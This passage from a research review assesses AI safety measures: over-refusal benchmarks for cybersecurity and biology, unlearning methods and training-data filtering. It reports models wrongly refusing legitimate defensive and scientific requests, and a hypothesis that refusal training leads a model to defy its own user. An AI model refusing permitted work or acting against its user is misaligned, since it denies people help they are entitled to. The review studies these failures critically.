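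Null-space projection was also compared with an earlier method, W-DOOR, at roughly equal levels of protection. After training with either method, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of HarmBench requests, and each method did better on some of the other safety tests. But W-DOOR cut the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 74.8% to 37.2%, while null-space projection left it at 75.1%. A loss as large as W-DOOR's was therefore caused by the method and was not necessary for that level of protection.

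Some trade-off remains. When Niu and colleagues recorded more general samples, the model kept more of its ability but became less safe, because the safety training had fewer directions left to use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that earlier remedies, including averaging, also leave a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further options for reasoning models, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning or using better safety examples written by an existing reasoning model.

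These remedies preserve a model's capabilities, but the model may still refuse legitimate requests. None of Niu and colleagues' seven general benchmarks tests for over-refusal.

### Refusing on the wrong cues

If nearly every training request that mentions a software exploit is paired with a refusal, the model can do well in training by refusing whenever the word "exploit" appears. To learn a finer distinction, it would need examples of harmless requests that contain the word and receive proper answers.

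*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) looks for this effect in 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, where every request served a defensive purpose. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of them overall. The model the paper describes as safety-focused refused 19.5%, and the open-source model refused 6.6%. Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised did not remove the difference.

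Attack vocabulary raised the risk of a refusal, but it can't explain most of the refusals. If those two groups made up all the conversations, only about 120 contained such words, and they produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Defenders would still have faced most of the refusals if they had replaced those words. The figures are totals for each model, so they don't show how many refusals came from training and how many from a filter.

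Refusals can also depend on what came earlier in a conversation. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight deployed systems on 150 cybersecurity requests, counting both refusals written by the model and blocks by the provider. The researchers sent requests either alone or after an invented exchange in which the assistant had accepted or refused a request. For the same final request, the systems complied less often after a refusal than after an acceptance or with no earlier exchange. One wrongful refusal may therefore make another more likely, and a user might do better to start a new conversation.

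### Why a refusal rate misranks models

A high refusal rate could mean that a model recognises danger well, or that it refuses nearly everything. To distinguish these, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used 47 sets of three protein-design requests in *RefusalBench*. The requests in each set involve the same task but different target proteins. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a pathogen under the tightest controls. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of other AI models classified the replies.

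They scored the models with Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that refuses nothing. In the main analysis, Weidener and colleagues counted dual-use requests as dangerous and benign ones as harmless. The overall rate in the table also includes borderline requests.

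| Model | Refused overall | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 have nearly the same J score, because neither treats a toxin much differently from a human protein. Ranking by refusal rate would instead make Kimi look like the safest model and Llama the least safe. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Kimi and had the highest J of all 19 models.

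The table also shows that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had usually refused. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so the extra refusals added no protection on this test. They might have made the model more resistant to people who disguise their requests, but RefusalBench does not measure that.

J depends heavily on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that openly ask for help in making something more harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when they replace the dual-use requests. The dual-use requests in the main test have a legitimate research purpose, so a refusal that counts as a success in J can also deny an answer to a scientist working on an antidote. J also gives equal weight to the rate of wrongful refusals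 and the rate of dangerous requests refused, although a service may receive thousands of harmless requests for every harmful one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use requests, but it partly answered another 64%, with caveats and omissions that J does not count.

On RefusalBench's 15 openly harmful requests, every refusal from a Claude model was returned as a block by a content filter. On the main test, 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues read as a sign of a few standard refusal messages. They therefore treat the results as describing access through each company's service, not the model weights alone. Whatever caused the refusals responded to more than alarming words. When the targets were ordinary human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

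### Tests of whole services in biology

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 biology requests, of which a model open to the general public should refuse 398 and answer 144. The researchers put each request to 52 models ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the requests it should refuse, the highest share of any model, and answered 76.3% of those it should answer, the lowest. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted requests, but many of them also answered most of those they should have refused.

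Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the highest share of dangerous requests, but it also refused many permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the dangerous requests, which is close enough to Sonnet's rate to count as equal protection on a test of this size. Like most of the other Claude models, it answered between 86% and 90% of the permitted requests, at least 10 points more than Sonnet. The four strictest models, all of them Claude models and including these two, answered most of the requests on one dangerous theme, which SecureBio does not name, so a model can refuse a good deal of harmless biology and still leave an obvious gap in its protection.

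Most of the wrongful refusals concerned risky subjects such as virology, biosafety and the history of bioweapons. General biology was affected much less, so a genetics student would probably notice very little. The 24% might understate the loss to a virologist, because BioTIER scores refusals of dangerous requests as correct. Of the 398 requests that count as dangerous, 149 concern techniques that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask about.

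Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026 on four models they had first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests in May and 73.5% in July, while the share of permitted requests it answered changed by no more than about 2 points. They take this as evidence that more safety need not mean less usefulness, and it is for the service as a whole. But it is only weak evidence about refusal training, because all of Gemini's refusals in May came from the model, and almost all of those in July came from Google's filter. Over the same period, the share of dangerous requests refused fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20.

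BioTIER and RefusalBench also report conflicting results for Kimi K2.6, which refused more than 90% of RefusalBench's harmless requests but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous ones. The model's training is very unlikely to explain both results. The cause might be a filter on one of the services used to access the model, or a difference in the prompts or scoring. Until someone finds the cause, Kimi's place at the top of the RefusalBench table is in some doubt.

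*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated the model's refusals from the provider's. The study gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task asked for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. One hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein that only the attached sequence file revealed to be a toxin. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, running every task three times.

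Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The researchers had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them, which made this result more likely. It is still good evidence that the wording of a request affects refusals more than the biology behind it. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91.

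Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 4%. The model therefore refused 4 of every 60 tasks it saw, or about 7%. This figure could understate the model's own caution, because the filter had probably removed the tasks most likely to trigger a refusal. To measure the effect of refusal training alone, a tester needs access to the model without the filter, or an open-weight model like those in which Yoon, Park and Ritter switched off the refusal feature.

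More reasoning might stop models from reacting to words, but the evidence so far is weak. Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one combination, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. The agents may have become more suspicious in general without getting much better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones.

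### A hypothesis about wider misbehaviour

Strong refusal training might also make a model act against its own user. In the November 2026 LessWrong post *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, simeon_c (2026) argues that training a model to withstand persistent, sophisticated attempts to extract forbidden help makes it overreact to anything close to what is forbidden, to the point of working against the user. The hypothesis rests on one incident in which an AI system defied simeon_c's cofounder. simeon_c blames the safeguards, but a single case cannot rule out other causes. The post proposes that outside researchers could test the hypothesis by giving models a series of tasks that come gradually closer to hacking and measuring whether misbehaviour towards the user increases. simeon_c predicts a steep rise, and suspects that external filters alone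 might produce some of the same effect. The post reports no such experiment, but if the prediction held, tests of skill and over-refusal would both understate how much refusal training harms users.

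## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, so that bypassing the model's refusals is not enough to reach it. Overall test scores usually fall by only a few points, but scores on subjects close to the removed material can fall much further. In the best-known experiment, a model that had lost most of the targeted knowledge about biological weapons also did no better than chance on introductory virology. Newer methods target the material more precisely, but published tests don't show whether they preserve knowledge of related science.

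### The objective

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log p. This is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set. Writing θ for the model's weights, the developer looks for the weights that minimise

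L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ),

where λ sets how strongly the retain set counts.

The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, note that retraining from scratch on the retain set alone would achieve this, much as filtering the data before training does, but usually takes too much compute. Unlearning approximates that result with less compute. The formula has terms only for the forget set and the retain set, so a harmless fact that appears in neither, such as how to store a vaccine, is protected only by what it has in common with the retain set.

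### Three algorithms and where they spill over

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss has no upper limit, and examples the model has already forgotten keep changing the weights as much as before, so continued training damages the model's other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

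Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Let r be the model's current probability of giving a forget-set answer, divided by its original probability. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting push on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, the multiplier has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was. Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results from NPO even when removing half of the TOFU authors, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth. But the brake responds only to how well the model has forgotten each example. Until it takes hold, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent and can damage the same neighbouring knowledge.

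Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* under the name CUT. It works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer to work on.
2. Choose a direction h in which to push that layer's activations. CUT takes the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and for the same sentence with "an expert". In RMU, as Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DUSK*, the direction is random.
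3. On forget-set text, train the chosen layer and the two before it so that the activations move from their original values by a fixed distance c along h.
4. On retain-set text, penalise any difference from the frozen copy.

With M for the activations of the model in training and M₀ for those of the frozen copy, the quantity to minimise is

‖M(x_forget) − (M₀(x_forget) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(x_retain) − M₀(x_retain)‖².

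Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so it has a natural stopping point. But it also affects any text whose activations resemble those of the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the method for pushing activations regardless of which features they represent.

The retain set makes this worse. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for it but used Wikipedia text instead, because unlearning worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Similar text tended to reteach the model what they were trying to remove. As a result, the training included little that would help the model keep its knowledge of ordinary virology.

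Knowledge that unlearning has removed can often be recovered, for example with a little further training, and tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this.

### Why neighbouring knowledge suffers

Removing one fact from a model can also damage related facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the change to a model with about 1 billion weights that would make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", and compared it with the changes that would remove other facts. It was 84% similar to the change for Madrid as the capital of Spain, but only around 8% similar to the changes for more distant facts, such as that diamond contains carbon. A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing either the link to France or the meaning of "capital", and most of the computed change was of the second,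 more general kind.

The same fact in Portuguese scored only 4%. Unlearning the fact about Paris in English might therefore damage the fact about Madrid in English more than the fact about Paris in Portuguese. These percentages compare changes to the weights, so they indicate which facts are at risk but not how many the model would lose.

Dual-use subjects have the same problem on a larger scale. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons. Harmless and hazardous work share their vocabulary. They also use the same general concepts, which a model builds in its early and middle layers, and diverge mainly in the deeper layers. And a network stores more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several things. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous both need to know how the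 virus enters a cell, and the model probably doesn't store that knowledge separately for each.

Some of the damage comes from the forget set itself and should be easier to prevent. Li and colleagues filled theirs with research papers and passages from GitHub. Sondej and Yang point out that existing forget sets are mostly benign text, so the training also raises the loss on many harmless sentences. They instead used three short sentences for each fact and found that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the disruption.

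### What the usual test misses

The standard test of forgetting is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published along with CUT. It originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public version. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads to dangerous information or is close to it, so that the test itself would not help an attacker. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers usually also test the model on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, to check that it remains useful. An unlearning method does well if the model's WMDP score falls towards 25% and its MMLU score stays the same.

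Li and colleagues used CUT to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two models, Zephyr-7B (7 billion weights) and Yi-34B (34 billion). The table also shows what share of each score's margin above chance remained, calculated as (score after − 25)/(score before − 25), or zero if the model ended below chance.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Kept | Yi-34B | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 11% | 76.3 → 30.9 | 12% |
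| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 0% | 45.8 → 29.2 | 20% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 96% | 72.9 → 69.0 | 92% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 98% | 88.2 → 81.9 | 90% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 0% | 56.6 → 27.7 | 9% |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 88% | 67.0 → 52.0 | 64% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 66% | 84.0 → 46.0 | 36% |

By this measure, unlearning removed introductory virology at least as thoroughly as the hazardous biology it was aimed at. This barely affects the overall MMLU score. If all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr's 29.5-point loss in virology would lower the average by only half a point. General biology scores were almost unchanged, so the damage was concentrated in the fields where virologists and security engineers work. Some of the smaller changes, such as Zephyr's 3-point change in computer science, could be due to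 chance, since MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject on average.

Li and colleagues reported these losses themselves and called for more precise methods. They chose not to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the protection would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also suggested that a developer could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists, which is a form of trusted access.

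A WMDP score near 25% also can't distinguish a model that has lost only the dangerous facts from one that breaks down whenever a virus comes up. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested for such breakdowns in BLUR, a benchmark for cases where forgotten and retained knowledge overlap. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term common in the forget set. One abstract algebra question, for example, gained the option "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. The right answers stayed the same, but an RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or another method called SCRUB. RMU had apparently made the model sensitive to certain words, much as refusal training can, and an unaltered MMLU contains too few of those words to reveal it.

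### Unlearning one subject at a time

One proposal for a more thorough test is to unlearn each of many subjects in turn and record the effect on all the others. With MMLU's 57 subjects, this would give a 57-by-57 grid of scores, with a row for each unlearned model and a column for each subject tested. Ideally, each model would score close to 25% on the subject it was meant to forget, shown on the diagonal, and match the original model on all the others.

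The proposed single score multiplies the strength of the forgetting by the average share of ability kept in the other 56 subjects. Strength is highest when the model scores exactly 25% on the forgotten subject, which is chance, since a model that scores much lower must still retain enough of the subject to avoid the right answers. But the average, like the overall MMLU score, can hide severe damage to one subject. Losing all ability in a related subject would lower the average by less than 2%, so the tester should also report the worst-hit subject in each row.

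Li and colleagues in effect filled in parts of three rows by using CUT on Zephyr-7B to remove physics, law and economics separately, and testing a related subject each time.

| Removed | Score in removed subject | Related subject | Score in related subject | Kept | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 89% | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 16% | 58.6 → 50.8 |
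| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 57% | 58.6 → 56.1 |

They had picked subjects that seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU, so these losses may be on the low side. Mathematics scores seem not to have fallen, but Zephyr was hardly better than chance at mathematics to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. Whether the law result counts as collateral damage depends on whether someone who wants a model to forget law would want it to remember jurisprudence, which test scores can't determine. Similarly, a developer removing bioweapons knowledge has to decide whether the model should keep its knowledge of virology before anyone can count the loss of that knowledge as collateral damage.

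### Mixed questions and shared facts

Real requests don't always fit neatly into either the knowledge a model should lose or the knowledge it should keep. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon.

BLUR approximates such cases by joining a question from the forget set to an unrelated harmless one. It does this for four existing benchmarks, which cover TOFU's invented authors, Harry Potter, WMDP and famous people. To score an answer, BLUR finds the longest sequence of words that also appears, in the same order, in the original model's answer to the harmless question alone. It then divides the number of words in that sequence by the number in the original answer. If the original answer had 20 words and 8 of them appeared in the same order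 in the new answer, the score would be 0.4.

On WMDP, a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 0.23 on harmless questions asked alone and 0.06 when they were asked alongside a forget-set question. The score fell from 0.19 to 0.06 for NPO and from 0.33 to 0.10 for SCRUB. On Harry Potter and famous people, scores mostly fell by a factor of two to three.

These figures probably overstate the damage. A correct answer in different words scores badly, which may explain part of the low scores even for harmless questions asked alone. Hu and colleagues also give no score for the original model on the joined questions. In their printed example, the original model stated Euler's theorem differently when a question about norovirus came first, so some of the fall must come from asking two things at once. Separating that from the effect of unlearning would require running the same test on the original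 model.

DUSK has a firmer baseline. Jeung and colleagues invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them. All five documents describe the same 60 professors, in different styles, and each also describes 12 who appear in no other document. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on all five, then tried to make it forget one. Facts about the shared professors should survive, because the other four documents also contain them. The baseline is another copy of the model trained without the unwanted document, which is the ideal that unlearning tries to imitate.

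They used seven measures. The table shows the four that cover knowledge and ability. The other three test whether the model still reproduces the document's exact wording, and whether it treats the forgotten and retained texts as a retrained model would. The scores for facts measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | General tests |
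|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Across all nine methods in the study, the score for shared facts ended between 33.5 and 74.0, while the average on general tests never fell by more than 5 points. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once the score for facts in the other documents dropped below 70, so the size of those losses partly reflects the threshold they chose. That threshold did not apply to shared facts, where most methods had larger losses. Training on the retain set helped gradient ascent keep more of the shared facts, but the model also forgot less of what it was supposed to forget.

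The retrained model lacked the unwanted facts and kept the shared ones, so these losses were avoidable in principle. That is strong evidence against the unlearning methods, but weaker evidence that similar losses can be avoided in science. One invented professor's hobby has no bearing on another's birthplace, but harmless and hazardous knowledge of virology depend on each other, so even a model retrained without any hazardous data might be worse at virology.

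### More selective methods

Most methods damage the model and rely on the retain set to repair it. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by Sondej, Yang and others, argues that it is better to avoid the damage. Pretraining has already tuned the weights at great expense, and repairing them takes a lot of computing and may not undo all of the damage.

Their first technique, disruption masking, checks each weight separately. Suppose that lowering a weight would help the model forget. If lowering it would also reduce the loss on the retain set, the change goes ahead. If it would increase that loss, the weight stays where it is. In symbols, with g_u for the forgetting gradient and g_r for the retaining gradient,

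g = g_u if sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and g = 0 otherwise.

The method uses a running average of recent retaining gradients, so that a single batch of text doesn't decide what counts as harmful.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested masking on models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights. When removing hazardous biology, they rejected any run that lowered MMLU by more than 1 point. But they had first removed all of MMLU's biology and health questions, so the limit did not cover the subjects most likely to be affected. A reader of the progress report noticed that the unmasked method in one comparison had damaged the model so much that it would have been almost useless, and suggested that better settings would have avoided this. The researchers agreed that forgetting more slowly would have reduced the damage but said it would have taken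 much longer. Part of masking's advantage may therefore be that it takes less computing.

Sondej and Yang later found that masking individual weights still allows some damage to other knowledge. They made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, used Rome as the fact to protect, and measured the harm to Madrid. With individual weights masked, the harm to Madrid was 33% as large as the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns of weights cut this to 5%. The test directly measured harm to a related fact, but it covered the unlearning of only one fact in a small model.

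Their next method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), goes further by removing what sentences have in common before computing the training change. In a simplified example, a layer's activations are (10, 1, 0) for the France sentence and (10, 0, 1) for the Spain sentence. The 10 represents what the sentences share, and the other numbers identify the country. Without CIR, the training change is proportional to the France activations, so its effect on each sentence depends on how much that sentence's activations overlap with them. The effect is 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 for France and 10 × 10 = 100 for Spain, so the Spain sentence is damaged almost as much. CIR sets the shared part to zero, which leaves (0, 1, 0) and reduces the effect to 1 for France and 0 for Spain. This change is much weaker, but the developer can repeat or enlarge it.

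In a real model, the shared part has many components. CIR takes these to be the average of the activations and the 24 directions in which they vary most, and removes them all. It does the same with 36 directions in the gradients. This assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact in question.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and stopped once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They report 30 times less disruption than with earlier methods, but this is mostly because they let those methods raise the loss by up to 3%. Their more useful result comes from applying the same 0.1% limit to two older methods, neither of which could lower WMDP accuracy by more than 1 point.

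It's not clear that this precision protects adjacent fields. The training included general biology text to preserve that knowledge, which should help, but Sondej and Yang give no scores for virology or any other neighbouring subject. If virology made up one token in a thousand of the Wikipedia text, the model's loss on virology could double without breaking the 0.1% limit. The main biology test covered only 112 facts, and Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would mean removing orders of magnitude more, so small losses could add up.

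Orthogonal boundary unlearning, which Ronchetti published in October 2026, targets dual-use knowledge. It resembles the null-space projection that Niu and colleagues used for refusal training, but it protects harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones instead of general text. Ronchetti used 2,076 harmless questions to find the directions to protect, which account for 95% of the activity in the layers to be changed, and applied gradient ascent to hazardous text in the remaining directions. The protected directions made up 8% of the total in these layers on average, which left most directions available for unlearning.

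The results for four models with 3 to 4 billion weights are below, in percent. The requests come from 519 pairs of harmless and hazardous questions that Ronchetti kept out of training.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 22.5 → 3.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 30.6 → 23.3 | 100 → 100 |
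| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 78.0 → 66.9 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

Three of the models kept their general knowledge but also nearly all of their hazardous knowledge. Qwen refused many more hazardous requests while still choosing the right answers on WMDP, so the method affected it more like refusal training than unlearning. Only Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Ronchetti acknowledges both problems. The study did not compare the method with RMU or NPO.

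The last column counts any reply that isn't a refusal, whether or not it is correct, so it doesn't show that harmless work in the same field was unaffected. Granite answered 99.8% of the harmless requests even after losing most of its above-chance score on MMLU, so this measure misses serious damage. Ronchetti also reports no loss in compliance for a version of Qwen trained without the protected directions. The paired questions could still provide the missing test of neighbouring knowledge if specialists graded the harmless answers for accuracy before and after unlearning.

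## Filtering training data and keeping risky knowledge separable

A developer can delete documents containing dangerous knowledge before training begins, instead of removing that knowledge from a finished model. In the most thorough published test, this did little harm to the model's general ability, but the test barely covered the fields closest to the deleted material. In a smaller experiment that did measure neighbouring fields, a narrow filter reduced the model's ability in them slightly, while a broad filter reduced it severely.

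Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including the scientists who need it. Several newer methods keep the risky text in training but tie what the model learns from it to a part of the model, or to a signal, that the developer controls. The developer can then offer the knowledge to some users and withhold it from others, although these methods also have drawbacks.

### How a filter works

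Checking hundreds of millions of documents closely would be expensive, so a filter usually starts with a crude test and saves the careful one for whatever fails it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a pipeline to remove text related to biological weapons:

1. **Make a blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on risky biology, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. This produced 6,178 terms.
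2. **Screen everything.** A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of web documents passed, at almost no cost.
3. **Look closely at the rest.** A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimates the probability that a document covers the unwanted subject.
4. **Remove what scores too high.** The researchers set the threshold at about 1%, because they preferred removing too much to missing something.
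5. **Train the model from scratch** on the remaining text, repeating a little of it to keep the total amount of training the same.

Running both checks on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. That percentage should be smaller for larger models, because the filter processes each document once regardless of the model's size.

### The results of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first stage used 500 billion tokens from the web, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of following instructions. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. Their weak filter did the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where the filter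 removed 4.96% of documents.

They measured protection with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, where chance is 25%, so they dropped 405 that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version that checks which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, without ever showing it the options together. Chance is also 25% on this version.

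| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Average of these four | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat proxy, options not shown | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

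Much of the weak filter's apparent improvement to the model is probably noise, because nearly all of the rise in the average comes from LAMBADA, and elsewhere in the paper the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on that test. The strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU is more likely to be real. On a test of that size, the choice of questions alone would rarely produce such a gap, and another model that had the strong filter only in the second stage also scored 43.2%. The strong filter gave slightly more protection than the weak one on one version of the proxy test and slightly less on the other, so its extra deletions added very little protection.

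The finding that the weak filter causes no general loss holds up on these four tests. It is weaker evidence about models with more knowledge of biology, because the models tested had learned little advanced biology and so couldn't lose much of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, whereas OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, scores 67%.

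The filtered models still resisted learning about risky biology when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on papers about it, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Defences added after training had failed much sooner. This resistance also hinders legitimate users, because a vaccine company that downloads the model will find it just as hard to add the missing knowledge.

An easier option for the company is to give the model the relevant paper. On 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of such papers, the filtered models did well when they were given the abstract with the question. An attacker who has the right paper can also give it to the model, so filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for.

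### What a practising biologist would lose

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of harmless biology with two MMLU subjects, high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap with the WMDP questions. This is a sensible check that a filter spares basic biology, but it omits the subjects where a specialist would expect to notice a loss.

Judging by the blocklist, the loss could reach well beyond virology. A random sample of 100 of its terms includes Taq DNA polymerase and T4 DNA ligase, two enzymes found in most molecular biology laboratories. It also includes a common growth medium for cells, a commercial kit for extracting DNA and the word "bioinformatics". Two terms are enough to flag a document. A protocol for cloning a tomato gene could easily mention both enzymes, and the strong filter would delete it.

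In a test on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. More than a third of the documents in that mixture were about risky biology. Such documents are far rarer on the open web, so a larger share of the blocklist's flags there are probably mistakes. Another of the researchers' filters supports this. It used the classifier in both stages and removed only documents that scored above 50%, which came to 0.94% of the first-stage documents. By that standard, roughly eight out of nine documents that the blocklist removed in the first stage, about 30 million in all, were probably harmless.

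The researchers also printed a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed in the second stage, after the classifier had looked at them. They include:

- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a study of blood cells from people with hepatitis B
- an account of why the body rejects transplanted lungs
- an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics
- a question about a common error in single-cell RNA sequencing
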